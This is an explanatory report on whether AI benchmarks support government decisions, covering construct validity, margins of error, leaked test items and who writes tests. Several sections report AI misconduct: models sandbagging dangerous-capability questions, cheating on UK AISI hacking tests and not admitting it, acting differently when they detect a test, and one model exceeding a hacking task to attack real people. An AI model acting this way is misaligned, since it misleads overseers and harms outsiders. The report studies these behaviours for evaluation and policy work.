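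The missing definition also makes disagreements hard to resolve. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a test that measures text demeaning social groups. Disabled people might object that the testers' list of demeaning phrases leaves out calling them "inspirational". An auditor might find a software bug that omits one kind of phrase from the total. A programmer can fix the bug but has no special authority to settle the objection, which is about what "demeaning" means.

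The further a conclusion goes beyond a test's questions, the more evidence the test needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, with GPQA, the science benchmark in Inspect Evals. It has 448 questions, and experts with PhDs get about 65% right. They find that a high score is mostly good evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in other sciences or on open-ended questions, and gives little support to a claim about general reasoning.

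A benchmark that is poor evidence for a company's advertised claim may still be good evidence for a narrower one. This helps officials, because narrowing the conclusion is often easier than improving the test. But the conclusion must still be broad enough to support the decision. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if the benchmarks used to classify models under the AI Act do not capture the risk, the classification may be meaningless.

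### Four steps from an answer to a restriction

Suppose an agency owns a test of 600 multiple-choice questions on laboratory chemistry. The agency forbids the public release of any model that scores above 65%, on the ground that such a model would substantially help someone planning a chemical attack. A new model answers 402 questions correctly, or 67%.

Kane usually divides the reasoning behind such a decision into scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. These fit this case well, although he offered them as "examples and not as a checklist", according to *The interpretation-use argument*, an article on assessment in the health professions.

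**Scoring** is the step from the model's answers to its marks. The agency needs evidence that the answer key is right, for instance from chemists who answer the questions without seeing it. It also needs to check the test records for refusals and cheating. If the key is wrong on 18 questions, the score could be off by three points, which is more than the gap between the model and the threshold. If the model declined to answer 60 questions and the agency left those out, the score would rise from 67% to 74%.

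Outside reviewers can find such problems only if they can see how the model did on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot properly examine what AI benchmark scores mean without results for individual items.

**Generalisation** is the step from these 600 questions to all the similar questions that the agency might have asked. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates "benchmark accuracy", the share of the test questions that a model gets right, from "generalized accuracy", its expected performance on the wider set. The agency knows the model's benchmark accuracy but has to estimate its generalized accuracy. To do that, it needs a sensible plan for sampling topics, enough questions, and good reason to believe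 that the developer did not train on them. The report also shows how to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score.

Even a careful sampling plan may not be enough to support a fixed threshold. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, probably because the two teams collected images slightly differently, but the models' ranking stayed the same. If chemistry questions behave similarly, a second team could follow the agency's instructions, write 600 new questions and find that the same model scores well below 65%.

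**Extrapolation** is the step from test questions to real life. Someone planning an attack would need help noticing mistakes, replacing missing equipment and working safely, and might fail for lack of manual skill even with good advice. A multiple-choice test could therefore exaggerate the danger. It could also understate it, because a model that first gets a question wrong may get it right after a few more messages. Useful evidence would include uplift studies with harmless laboratory tasks and people of different skill levels.

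Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that good studies of separate steps may not support a conclusion when combined. The agency might have a sound benchmark result for a bare model with its safeguards off, and a sound uplift study of chemistry students who used a finished product with safeguards and web search. Both concern "the model" and "chemistry", but the agency cannot infer from the benchmark result how the product would perform, and the students may have little in common with an attacker. Reynolds recommends comparing five things wherever an argument combines two studies: what the researchers tested, on which population, under what conditions, with what outcome, and when.

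This problem has already misled buyers of legal software. Companies treated the design of their research tools as proof of accuracy, advertising them as free of invented answers because they looked up real documents. That design gave reason to hope for accuracy, but Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues later tested the tools and found invented answers on more than 17% of queries.

**Decision** is the step from the model's real-life abilities to the ban. The agency needs evidence that the ban would prevent more harm than it causes and that 65% is a sensible threshold. An accurate test can still fail at this step. Cook and Hatala give the example of a blood test for prostate cancer, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it causes many false alarms and unnecessary biopsies, and treating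 the cancers it finds often does not help. Similarly, if anyone could already download a model that scored 70%, banning this one would inconvenience chemists and stop very few attackers.

Freiesleben and Zezulka add that a decision rule should treat different groups fairly and not harm the wider system. The chemistry rule might fail the second requirement if developers responded by removing chemistry from their training data, which would lower the score and make their models worse at teaching the subject.

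A good result on one step cannot make up for a bad one on another, so the agency should spend its effort on the weakest step. That is probably extrapolation, although scoring and generalisation are much easier to study. The amount of evidence should also depend on what is at stake. Cook and Hatala, like Wallach and colleagues, want higher standards for tests with serious consequences. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest in a policy brief that developers should have to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before a system is used in a critical field such as healthcare. An agency could reasonably follow the same rule and publish its reasoning for each step, even if it kept the questions secret.

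### Is 67% above 65%?

The generalisation step has a part that the agency can calculate. If the 600 questions are independent samples from a much larger set, the standard error of the invented score is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 63% to 71%. The threshold of 65% lies inside it. A model that could answer exactly 65% of all such questions would still score 67% or more about one time in six, purely through luck in which questions came up.

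The real uncertainty is probably larger, because test questions often come in groups. Suppose the chemists wrote 60 descriptions of experiments and ten questions about each. A model that understands an experiment will tend to get most of its questions right, so the tenth question adds less information than the first. If the correlation between answers within a group is 0.2, the agency should divide the number of questions by

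1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

The 600 questions then carry about as much information as 214 independent ones. The standard error rises to 3.2 points and the margin of error to about 6.3, so the interval runs from about 61% to 73%. A model exactly at the threshold would have a more than one-in-four chance of scoring 67% or higher.

Miller worked out how to apply such corrections to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, the corrected standard errors can be more than three times as large as those testers usually report. The paper also says that when a model's answers are partly random, scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

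To reduce the margin of error to two points, the agency would need about 2,100 independent questions, or about 5,900 if they came in groups of ten. Alternatively, it could define the rule in terms of the 600 questions themselves. Sampling error would then no longer matter, and the model's score of 67% would be above the 65% threshold. But the agency is worried about a wider ability, which the 600 questions only sample.

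If the agency keeps its test as it is, it has to decide how to treat a model whose interval includes 65%, as this one's does. It could ban a model only when the whole interval lies above 65%, which would let this one go on sale, or allow a model only when the whole interval lies below 65%, which would ban it. The choice depends on whether a mistaken release would be worse than a mistaken ban, which no statistical formula can determine.

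If the agency obtained a million questions of the same kind and the model again scored 67%, the margin of error would fall below 0.2 points, even with the questions in groups of ten. The agency could be almost certain that the model scores above 65% on such questions. But it still would not know whether the model would help an attacker, because every question asks for a choice between four answers about laboratory chemistry.

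The extra questions do not even show why the model does well. It might understand chemistry, remember textbooks, or be good at ruling out implausible options. Reynolds points out that adding items written under the same narrow rule may not separate these explanations, since each can fit every result. If 3% of the first 600 answers in the key were wrong, and the same chemists wrote the rest, about 3% of the million would be wrong too. The agency would learn more about what it wants to know from an uplift study with 100 people, even though the margin of error would be much wider.

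Problems of this kind are common. Reynolds cites a review by Bean and colleagues that found weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks.

### When prediction is enough

Some theorists think testers don't need constructs. The psychologist Anne Anastasi, whom Cronbach and Meehl quote, wrote that it is "pure speculation" to claim a test measures anything beyond its criterion, the specific outcome used to check it. Lissitz and Samuelsen made a milder case in 2007, which Salaudeen and colleagues largely follow. If scores on Olympiad mathematics problems reliably predict scores on university algebra questions, people can use the Olympiad scores to make that prediction without agreeing on what "mathematical reasoning" is.

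Cronbach and Meehl accepted part of this themselves. They wrote that an employer does not care whether workers can arrange wooden blocks, but may use a block test if it predicts something that matters on the job.

The argument works well for many government uses of AI. For example, a tax office that wants a model to send incoming letters to the right department can try it on 5,000 letters that staff have already sorted, and then count how many letters the departments send back. The office doesn't need a theory of "letter comprehension", because it sees the outcome quickly and often, next month's letters will be much like last month's, and correct sorting is all it wants. If the test result stops predicting how well the model sorts, the office will notice within days from the returned letters.

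The chemistry test has none of these advantages. The agency cannot count chemical attacks by people who used each model, and new models may work differently from the ones it has studied. Cronbach and Meehl described a counsellor with a similar difficulty, who has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation where nobody has checked the test's predictions. The counsellor has to rely on a general idea such as anxiety and on what psychologists know about it.

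Developers can also change the relationship between score and outcome, a difficulty that does not arise with the letters in the tax office. A company that wants to get below 65% can train its model to fail chemistry questions in the agency's format. The model's scores would then fall, but it would be just as useful to an attacker.

Prediction also requires somebody to choose what to predict. The American healthcare software was built to predict costs, and it could have done this very accurately and still sent help to the wrong patients. People could see the mistake only by asking what "medical need" meant and whether costs were a fair measure of it. Those are questions about a construct, and even people who want only prediction have to answer them first.

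For dangerous abilities, an agency could take a middle course and check a benchmark against uplift studies on harmless tasks. Suppose it ran these studies on eight models, using harmless laboratory tasks, and found that benchmark scores closely predicted uplift. It could then give a ninth model only the benchmark and skip another study, which would be reasonable if the ninth model resembled the other eight. But if the ninth model could also watch a user's work through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, the agency would need to know why the scores had predicted uplift before it could guess whether they still did. In either case, it would have to argue separately that uplift on harmless tasks is evidence of how much a model would help with an attack.

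An agency can start validating a test without a perfect outcome to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl compare test development to the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Later they found that the readings were steadier than touch and fitted the physics of gases, and when touch and the thermometer disagreed, they believed the thermometer. An agency might begin by checking a chemistry test against the judgement of specialists, then add uplift studies and comparisons with other tests. If it kept collecting evidence after adopting the test, it might eventually have good reason to trust the score over the specialists.

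## What studies have found about the validity of current tests

Researchers have checked hundreds of published benchmarks for validity and found weaknesses in most of them. They selected benchmarks that had appeared at leading conferences, in reviews of AI safety or in developers' reports; government use was not a criterion. The results are therefore better evidence about the tests available to officials than about the tests officials have chosen. The main exception is the UK AI Security Institute's research on how models behave in its own tests.

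### How researchers build benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, drawn from 46,114 articles published by six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced the articles to 2,189, and a small language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts checked the 522 by hand and kept 445. For each one, they recorded how its authors had defined the construct, chosen the items, scored the answers and justified their conclusions.

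Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of those definitions covered disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the concept, and only 16% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, notes that a difference reported without a margin of error may still be real. But readers cannot tell whether it is, and neither can an official deciding whether a model is above a threshold.

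Test developers also often use whatever questions they can easily get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its organisers choose numbers that people can handle on paper, so a model's AIME score does not predict how well it performs with large numbers, a weakness of language models.

The review has two weaknesses. First, most articles had only one main reviewer, and when a second expert repeated the work on 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Second, the sample leaves out tests that companies and agencies release without academic review, so neither DualChem nor the NSA's classified benchmark could have been in it. Such tests may be better than average, because their owners can pay specialists, or worse, because no outsider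 has to approve them.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission reached similar conclusions in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups. They found the publications by starting from one well-known critique, then following its references and the later articles that cited it. This is a good way to find problems, but the review cannot show how common they are because it left out most articles that merely introduced or used a benchmark.

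A high test score can be misleading. In one case, a model seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Most of the X-rays with collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Such a model is of little use to a hospital because it finds patients whom doctors are already treating. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

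Other studies in the review concern choices that test designers make before any model is tested. Blagec and colleagues asked medical staff what they wanted AI to do and compared the answers with existing clinical benchmarks. Most benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmark. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Eriksson and colleagues wrote partly for policymakers, but their evidence concerns benchmarks in general because the Commission had not yet commissioned its own tests by the end of the period they reviewed.

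### Whether tests of the same quality agree

Two tests of the same construct should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

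Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of these, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. The other four ranked models differently from earlier published results, probably because the earlier testers had first shown the models worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. Both problems would also affect an agency that picked one of these benchmarks from a catalogue.

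Among the remaining 48, the capability benchmarks mostly agreed with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things. Tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they did with other tests of reasoning. An agency that publishes separate scores for reasoning and knowledge may therefore be reporting much the same thing twice.

Among safety benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two tests of the same concept was often close to zero and sometimes negative. Two governments that tested the same models for bias with different published benchmarks could therefore disagree about which model was worse.

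How a benchmark ranks models depends on how it is marked as well as on its subject. Benchmarks marked by a language model tended to rank models similarly, even when they were meant to measure different things. Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of answer format and subject together, and found that a shared format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

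They also examined BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Commercial developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a government buyer that asks a seller how it tested for bias could receive a score that mostly reflects how well the model reasons.

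The method can also provide evidence that a benchmark is valid. Researchers introduced tests of "over-refusal", which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, because ordinary refusal tests miss this failure. If the new tests are valid, models that refuse many harmful requests should also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and Desai and colleagues found this tendency. This check does not require agreement on a full definition of safety.

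Weak agreement with other tests does not prove that a safety test is bad. Bias may consist of several loosely related tendencies, in which case two sound tests can measure different ones. The high correlations among capability tests may come from a general ability that helps a model on all of them. The patterns held for models from before and after October 2024, so they are not limited to old models. But the sample contained only public, automatically marked benchmarks in which the model answers a single message. It left out multi-step tests such as the UK institute's hacking tests, and Desai and colleagues did not select benchmarks by whether a government had adopted them.

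### What safety benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure something well and still miss the danger officials care about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compared 210 safety benchmarks with the methods engineers use to assess risk. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for risks their developers had specified in advance, usually with fixed questions. Another 33 were designed to find new versions of known problems, and only two were designed to find dangers nobody had predicted. Only 72 included a statement of which risks they did not cover.

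Engineers usually describe a risk by how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but 166 of the benchmarks mainly counted passes and failures. On most of the benchmarks, a model could lose one point for either a rude joke or a recipe for poison. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

Yu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. They tried this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and with a public collection of real conversations. The last column below applies their formula to their figures:

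| Kind of request | Share refused | Share of all queries | Requests answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The model refused a larger share of sexual requests than of violent ones, yet it answered about six times as many sexual requests because people made them far more often. An official who saw only the refusal rates would wrongly conclude that the model answered more violent requests. (The published table lists 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures do not follow from the other columns.)

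This calculation works best for common harms. For chemical weapons, it would give a number close to zero because hardly anyone asks about them, although one good answer to the wrong person could matter more than 9,000 answers about sex. An agency would also need to estimate severity, and most of these benchmarks provide no basis for doing so. Yu and colleagues reviewed safety benchmarks in general and did not separately analyse the ones that governments use.

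European law makes gaps in what tests cover a practical problem. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act focuses on four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also lists abilities and tendencies that developers should consider when assessing those risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared that list with 194,955 benchmark questions. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each question by which of 22 abilities and tendencies it tested, after checking the model's classifications against those of experts on a sample of 597 questions.

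Gemini found no questions on whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. It found 5 on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 on cyberattacks. More than 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods, but this figure overstates how many tested it, because most were ordinary exam questions on which any wrong answer would count as a falsehood. Similarly, most of the 813 questions classed as testing "misalignment with human intent" asked about ethical theories, so a model could answer them correctly by knowing some philosophy.

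All of the nearly 195,000 questions come from six benchmarks, and two of those, BBQ and MMLU, supplied 89% of them. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in it, which matches the full MMLU download, but about 100,000 of those are practice questions for training models, and the test itself has about 14,000. Neither benchmark contains anything about models copying themselves, which is not very surprising for a test of stereotypes and a general-knowledge exam. The expert check is also weak evidence about the rarest subjects, because if only 17 of all the questions concern weapons, a sample of 597 will probably contain none.

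The finding is still useful because it shows that a developer could not demonstrate compliance using only the benchmarks that leading developers reported publicly. Prandi and colleagues drew five of their six benchmarks from that group. They do not rule out that a test of loss of control existed, and they acknowledge that developers also use specialised, often confidential, outside evaluations. They also did not examine the Commission's own tests, for which it had only recently invited bids.

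A newer paper, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), further weakens the claim of zero coverage. It describes a tool, built on the UK institute's Inspect software, that uses 19 public benchmarks to cover all four risks, including loss of control. The tool has 1,188 items, an average of about 300 per risk. Its developers linked each benchmark to specific harms, and each harm to a legal category, which makes their reasoning easier to challenge. But they relied on their own judgment to decide which benchmarks gave the clearest evidence. Public tests of loss of control therefore exist, but it is still unclear whether they measure it.

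### Leaked items and training towards the score

A public benchmark can lose its validity when models memorise its answers. Eriksson and colleagues describe an experiment from 2023 in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Both sets were easy, so the model had most likely memorised the older problems along with their answers.

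Outsiders can seldom check directly whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data, because they cannot see that data. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that developers had reported overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models. Researchers can instead write new questions that resemble the old ones. Bean and colleagues report that scores fell significantly when researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

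A modest leak of test questions can decide an official result. Suppose a model that can answer 60% of questions it has never seen takes the invented test of 600 chemistry questions, which has a 65% threshold. If it has memorised 100 of the questions, it gets those right along with 300 of the others, and scores 67%. The agency then bans a model that would have scored below the threshold without the leak. If schools could buy only tutoring software that passed the same test, the leak would help the developer, who would have much less reason to look for it.

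The evidence on leaks comes from public benchmarks and ends in 2024. It gives good reason to distrust high scores on the older public tests in Inspect Evals or Moonshot. It does not show whether items have leaked from DualChem or from the tests that agencies keep private, and only the developers and the owners of those tests can find out.

A benchmark's scores can mislead even if its questions stay secret. Bean and colleagues note that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they end up preferring methods that suit it, even if nobody trains on its questions. Some developers also train on material from the benchmark's dataset. Prandi and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on material from GSM8K and from MATH, a benchmark that is also in Inspect Evals. This material came from the part of each dataset meant for training, so it did not give the model the test's answers.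 But such training can still raise a model's score more than its mathematical ability, just as months of practice on past papers usually help a student more in the exam than in the subject.

Ren and colleagues, whose study Eriksson's team reviewed, found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. A company could therefore build a more capable model with new dangers, do no work on safety, and still truthfully report a better safety score.

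Official thresholds for dangerous abilities may instead give developers a reason to want a low score. In a 2024 study in the same review, van der Weij and colleagues got leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous abilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones. They also adjusted models to reach a chosen score. The study shows that this is possible but gives no evidence that any company has done it to a government. Still, an agency with a threshold of 65% has more reason than a researcher to be suspicious of a score of 64%.

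Models sometimes find ways to score on official tests without doing the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on the institute's hacking tests, in which a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The institute had a language model read the records and mark every attempt to break the rules or go outside the task. Every model the institute checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

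Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute therefore also reads the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. Reading them takes time, which is scarce when a developer is about to release a model. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

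### Models that recognise a test

Tests of behaviour depend on the model acting as it would elsewhere, and a model that recognises the test may act differently. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This finding comes from a government's own tests of models before release, but it covers monitoring in general, not just test recognition.

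A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Anthropic tried to measure the connection in its Claude Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during the company's own behaviour tests. In 43% of the records, an AI judge found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. A regulator would need to know both. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the results are too favourable, but they could also be too harsh if it takes risks because it thinks that nothing is real.

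An accident at the UK institute suggests that the second possibility is serious. In July 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking task on a simulated network, with its safeguards turned off and access to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to attack people outside the test through the software they worked on.

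Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

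Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to treat the situation as a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better in this investigation, but Anthropic, which built them, and the institute, which tested them, disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Given that disagreement, an official should hesitate to approve a model because of a good result, though they could reasonably hold one back because of a bad result.

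### When a flawed test is still worth running

Manheim's defence of imperfect tests rests mainly on the fact that officials must decide what to do about a model even if they don't test it. A hypothetical example shows how much an imperfect test can help. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 12 of those 20 but also 8 of the 80 safe ones. Without the test, an official would have to assume that every model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. With the test, that chance is 60% for a flagged model and 10% for one that passes, even though the test misses 40% of the dangerous models.

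This defence can fail if dangerous models learn to recognise the test. If the test in the same example now flags only 2 of the 20 dangerous models but still flags 8 of the 80 safe ones, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous whether it passes or is flagged. The test is then worthless, and it is harmful to an official who has not noticed the change and still believes that a model that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A flawed test can therefore help only if dangerous models remain more likely than safe ones to fail it and the people who use it know roughly how often it is wrong.

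Many of the benchmarks in these studies meet that standard for some purpose. Bean and colleagues applied their own checklist to GSM8K and found that it had no error analysis or held-out questions, and that its questions had probably leaked. They still judged it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, though weaker as evidence of logical reasoning. Comparisons between models can also be valid despite considerable error. Kimi K3 scored 44 percentage points below the average of leading US models on ExploitBench, and a few wrong answers in a marking key would not close that gap.

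The case for validity is strongest for tests in which the model performs the dangerous task in a controlled setting. In the UK institute's hacking tests, a model that finds the flag by breaking into the system directly demonstrates that ability. Officials don't have to infer it from multiple-choice answers or agree on what "cyber capability" means before they take the result seriously. Recognising that it is being tested also doesn't give the model new skills. Testers still have to rule out cheating and assess how closely the simulated system resembles a real one, where staff watch for intruders. But these questions are narrower than whether a model's answers to chemistry questions predict chemical attacks.

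Success in a test for a dangerous ability is much better evidence that a model has the ability than failure is that it lacks it. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it held back. A government can therefore use a success as a reason for precautions, but it should not treat a failure as proof that the model is safe, at least until other testers have made a serious effort to get better results from it.

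Realistic tests also carry risks. The UK institute allowed internet access in its July test because a real attacker would have it, and this let the model reach real people. The institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reassessed its test design, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing. The institute had to decide for itself whether to pause the tests, and pausing was probably the right choice.

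The defence is much weaker for tests of bias, harmlessness and good conduct. These tests often disagree with one another, and models can increasingly detect when their conduct is being tested. An agency can still use such a test to find particular faults, because a model that insults disabled users in a test has a fault whatever "bias" means. But the agency cannot treat a high score as proof that the model is fair or safe. Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to combine benchmark scores with other evidence, such as attempts by experts to make a model misbehave and monitoring while people use it. This other evidence adds little assurance if it shares the benchmark's weakness, for example if the model can detect the experts' tests equally well.

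## Who writes the questions and what they decide

Two published tests of bias can rank the same models in opposite orders, partly because their authors define bias differently. More testing cannot settle which definition is right, because an author has to choose one before testing can start. Benchmarks contain many such choices, and a government that adopts a benchmark adopts them too, often without anyone in the agency having discussed them.

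### What a test's author decides

Suppose a health ministry wants to recommend chatbots to people with depression and asks a small research team to write a test of whether a chatbot's advice is safe. The team must make at least six choices, each of which depends partly on specialist knowledge and partly on what people value.

| Choice | What specialists can find out | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
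| Construct | Which kinds of advice have harmed patients | Whether advice can count as "safe" if it is cold or preachy |
| Items | What people with depression write to chatbots | Whether to include messages from teenagers |
| Correct answers | Which replies lead people to seek help | How far a chatbot should respect someone who refuses help |
| Language | Whether a translated message still sounds natural | Which languages are worth the cost |
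| Weights | How often each kind of mistake occurs | How many unhelpful replies are as bad as one missed emergency |
| Threshold | How many current chatbots would pass at 85% | How much risk to accept in return for cheap help at any hour |

The weight given to each type of message can by itself determine which chatbot scores higher. In a hypothetical test, half the messages come from people in danger and half from people who are sad but not in danger. Model A replies well to 95% of the first group but only 70% of the second, because it often tells sad people to ring an emergency line. Model B manages 85% and 90%. If both groups count equally, B wins by 87.5% to 82.5%. If messages from people in danger count four times as much, A wins by 90% to 86%. A statistician can calculate both results but has no special knowledge of whether four is the right weight.

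Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote *Measurement and Fairness*, and the information scholar Deirdre Mulligan regard such choices as a form of government. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, they give the example of software that sorts public comments on proposed US regulations by "relevance". The software's designers, who may work for an outside supplier, now decide which comments are relevant before officials read any of them, a decision officials used to make themselves.

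Specialists may also disagree about the correct answers. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed a developer of a mental-health benchmark who found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. The developer held training sessions and group discussions, then had the psychiatrists label the data several times. Another developer thought low agreement was useful information, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views.

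Most test authors treat disagreement over labels as a fault to remove. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the 210 safety benchmarks they studied came with some admission of uncertainty about the labels, and Li and colleagues note that authors often set a minimum level of agreement and drop the borderline items. Dropping these items makes a test more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which people's values differ most, so an official who reads the finished test will probably think its subject is less disputed than it is.

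### Who the authors are

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traced which datasets machine-learning researchers used in their papers and found that more than half of the uses were of datasets produced by just twelve institutions.

The questions often reflect where their authors live. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Angelie Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Several of the 20 had too many questions about men and about Western places. *Global MMLU* (Singh and colleagues, 2024) checked questions from the MMLU exam and found that about 85% of those requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. The US government's CAISI ran MMMLU, which translates the exam's questions without changing their subjects, when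 it assessed a Chinese model in late 2025, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

An average score hides a test's slant toward some regions. If 90 of 100 questions concern Europe and North America and 10 concern Africa, a model that gets 95% of the first group right and 30% of the second scores 88.5%. An official in Kenya who saw only the total might buy a model that answers few questions about Kenya correctly. The slant matters much less for tests of dangerous abilities, because chemical reactions work the same way everywhere.

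Little research exists on what benchmark developers think their tests are for. Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers hoped that people would use their work to measure progress and compare models. One also wanted people to use it to hold companies to account, and suggested that benchmarks could make government regulations testable. But the developers had little idea whether any of this was happening. One had put a benchmark on a public website and presented it at a conference, but still did not know whether anyone had adopted it.

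Only one of the five developers updated a benchmark regularly. That developer estimated an "expiration date" for each set of questions, assuming that models would soon learn anything published. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They lacked money, new data or a reason to think anyone would notice an update. Those who worked in industry based their own companies' safety decisions on internal tests, attempts to make the model misbehave, and records of what users did, rather than on published benchmarks.

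The interviewers found their five participants through their own contacts and social media, so the group cannot represent the whole field, and none specialised in weapons or hacking. Still, the interviews suggest a practical danger that an agency may assume a benchmark's author is maintaining it when the author has moved on and does not know the agency uses it. Li and colleagues suggest that NIST could collect information on which benchmarks people use and pass it back to the authors, which would cost little and might persuade some to keep maintaining their benchmarks.

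### The argument for public authorisation

People who object to small groups writing official tests can put their case in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Writing a test involves judgements of value.
2. When a government adopts the test, those judgements gain public force.
3. Judgements with public force need public authorisation.
4. So the authors' judgements need public authorisation.

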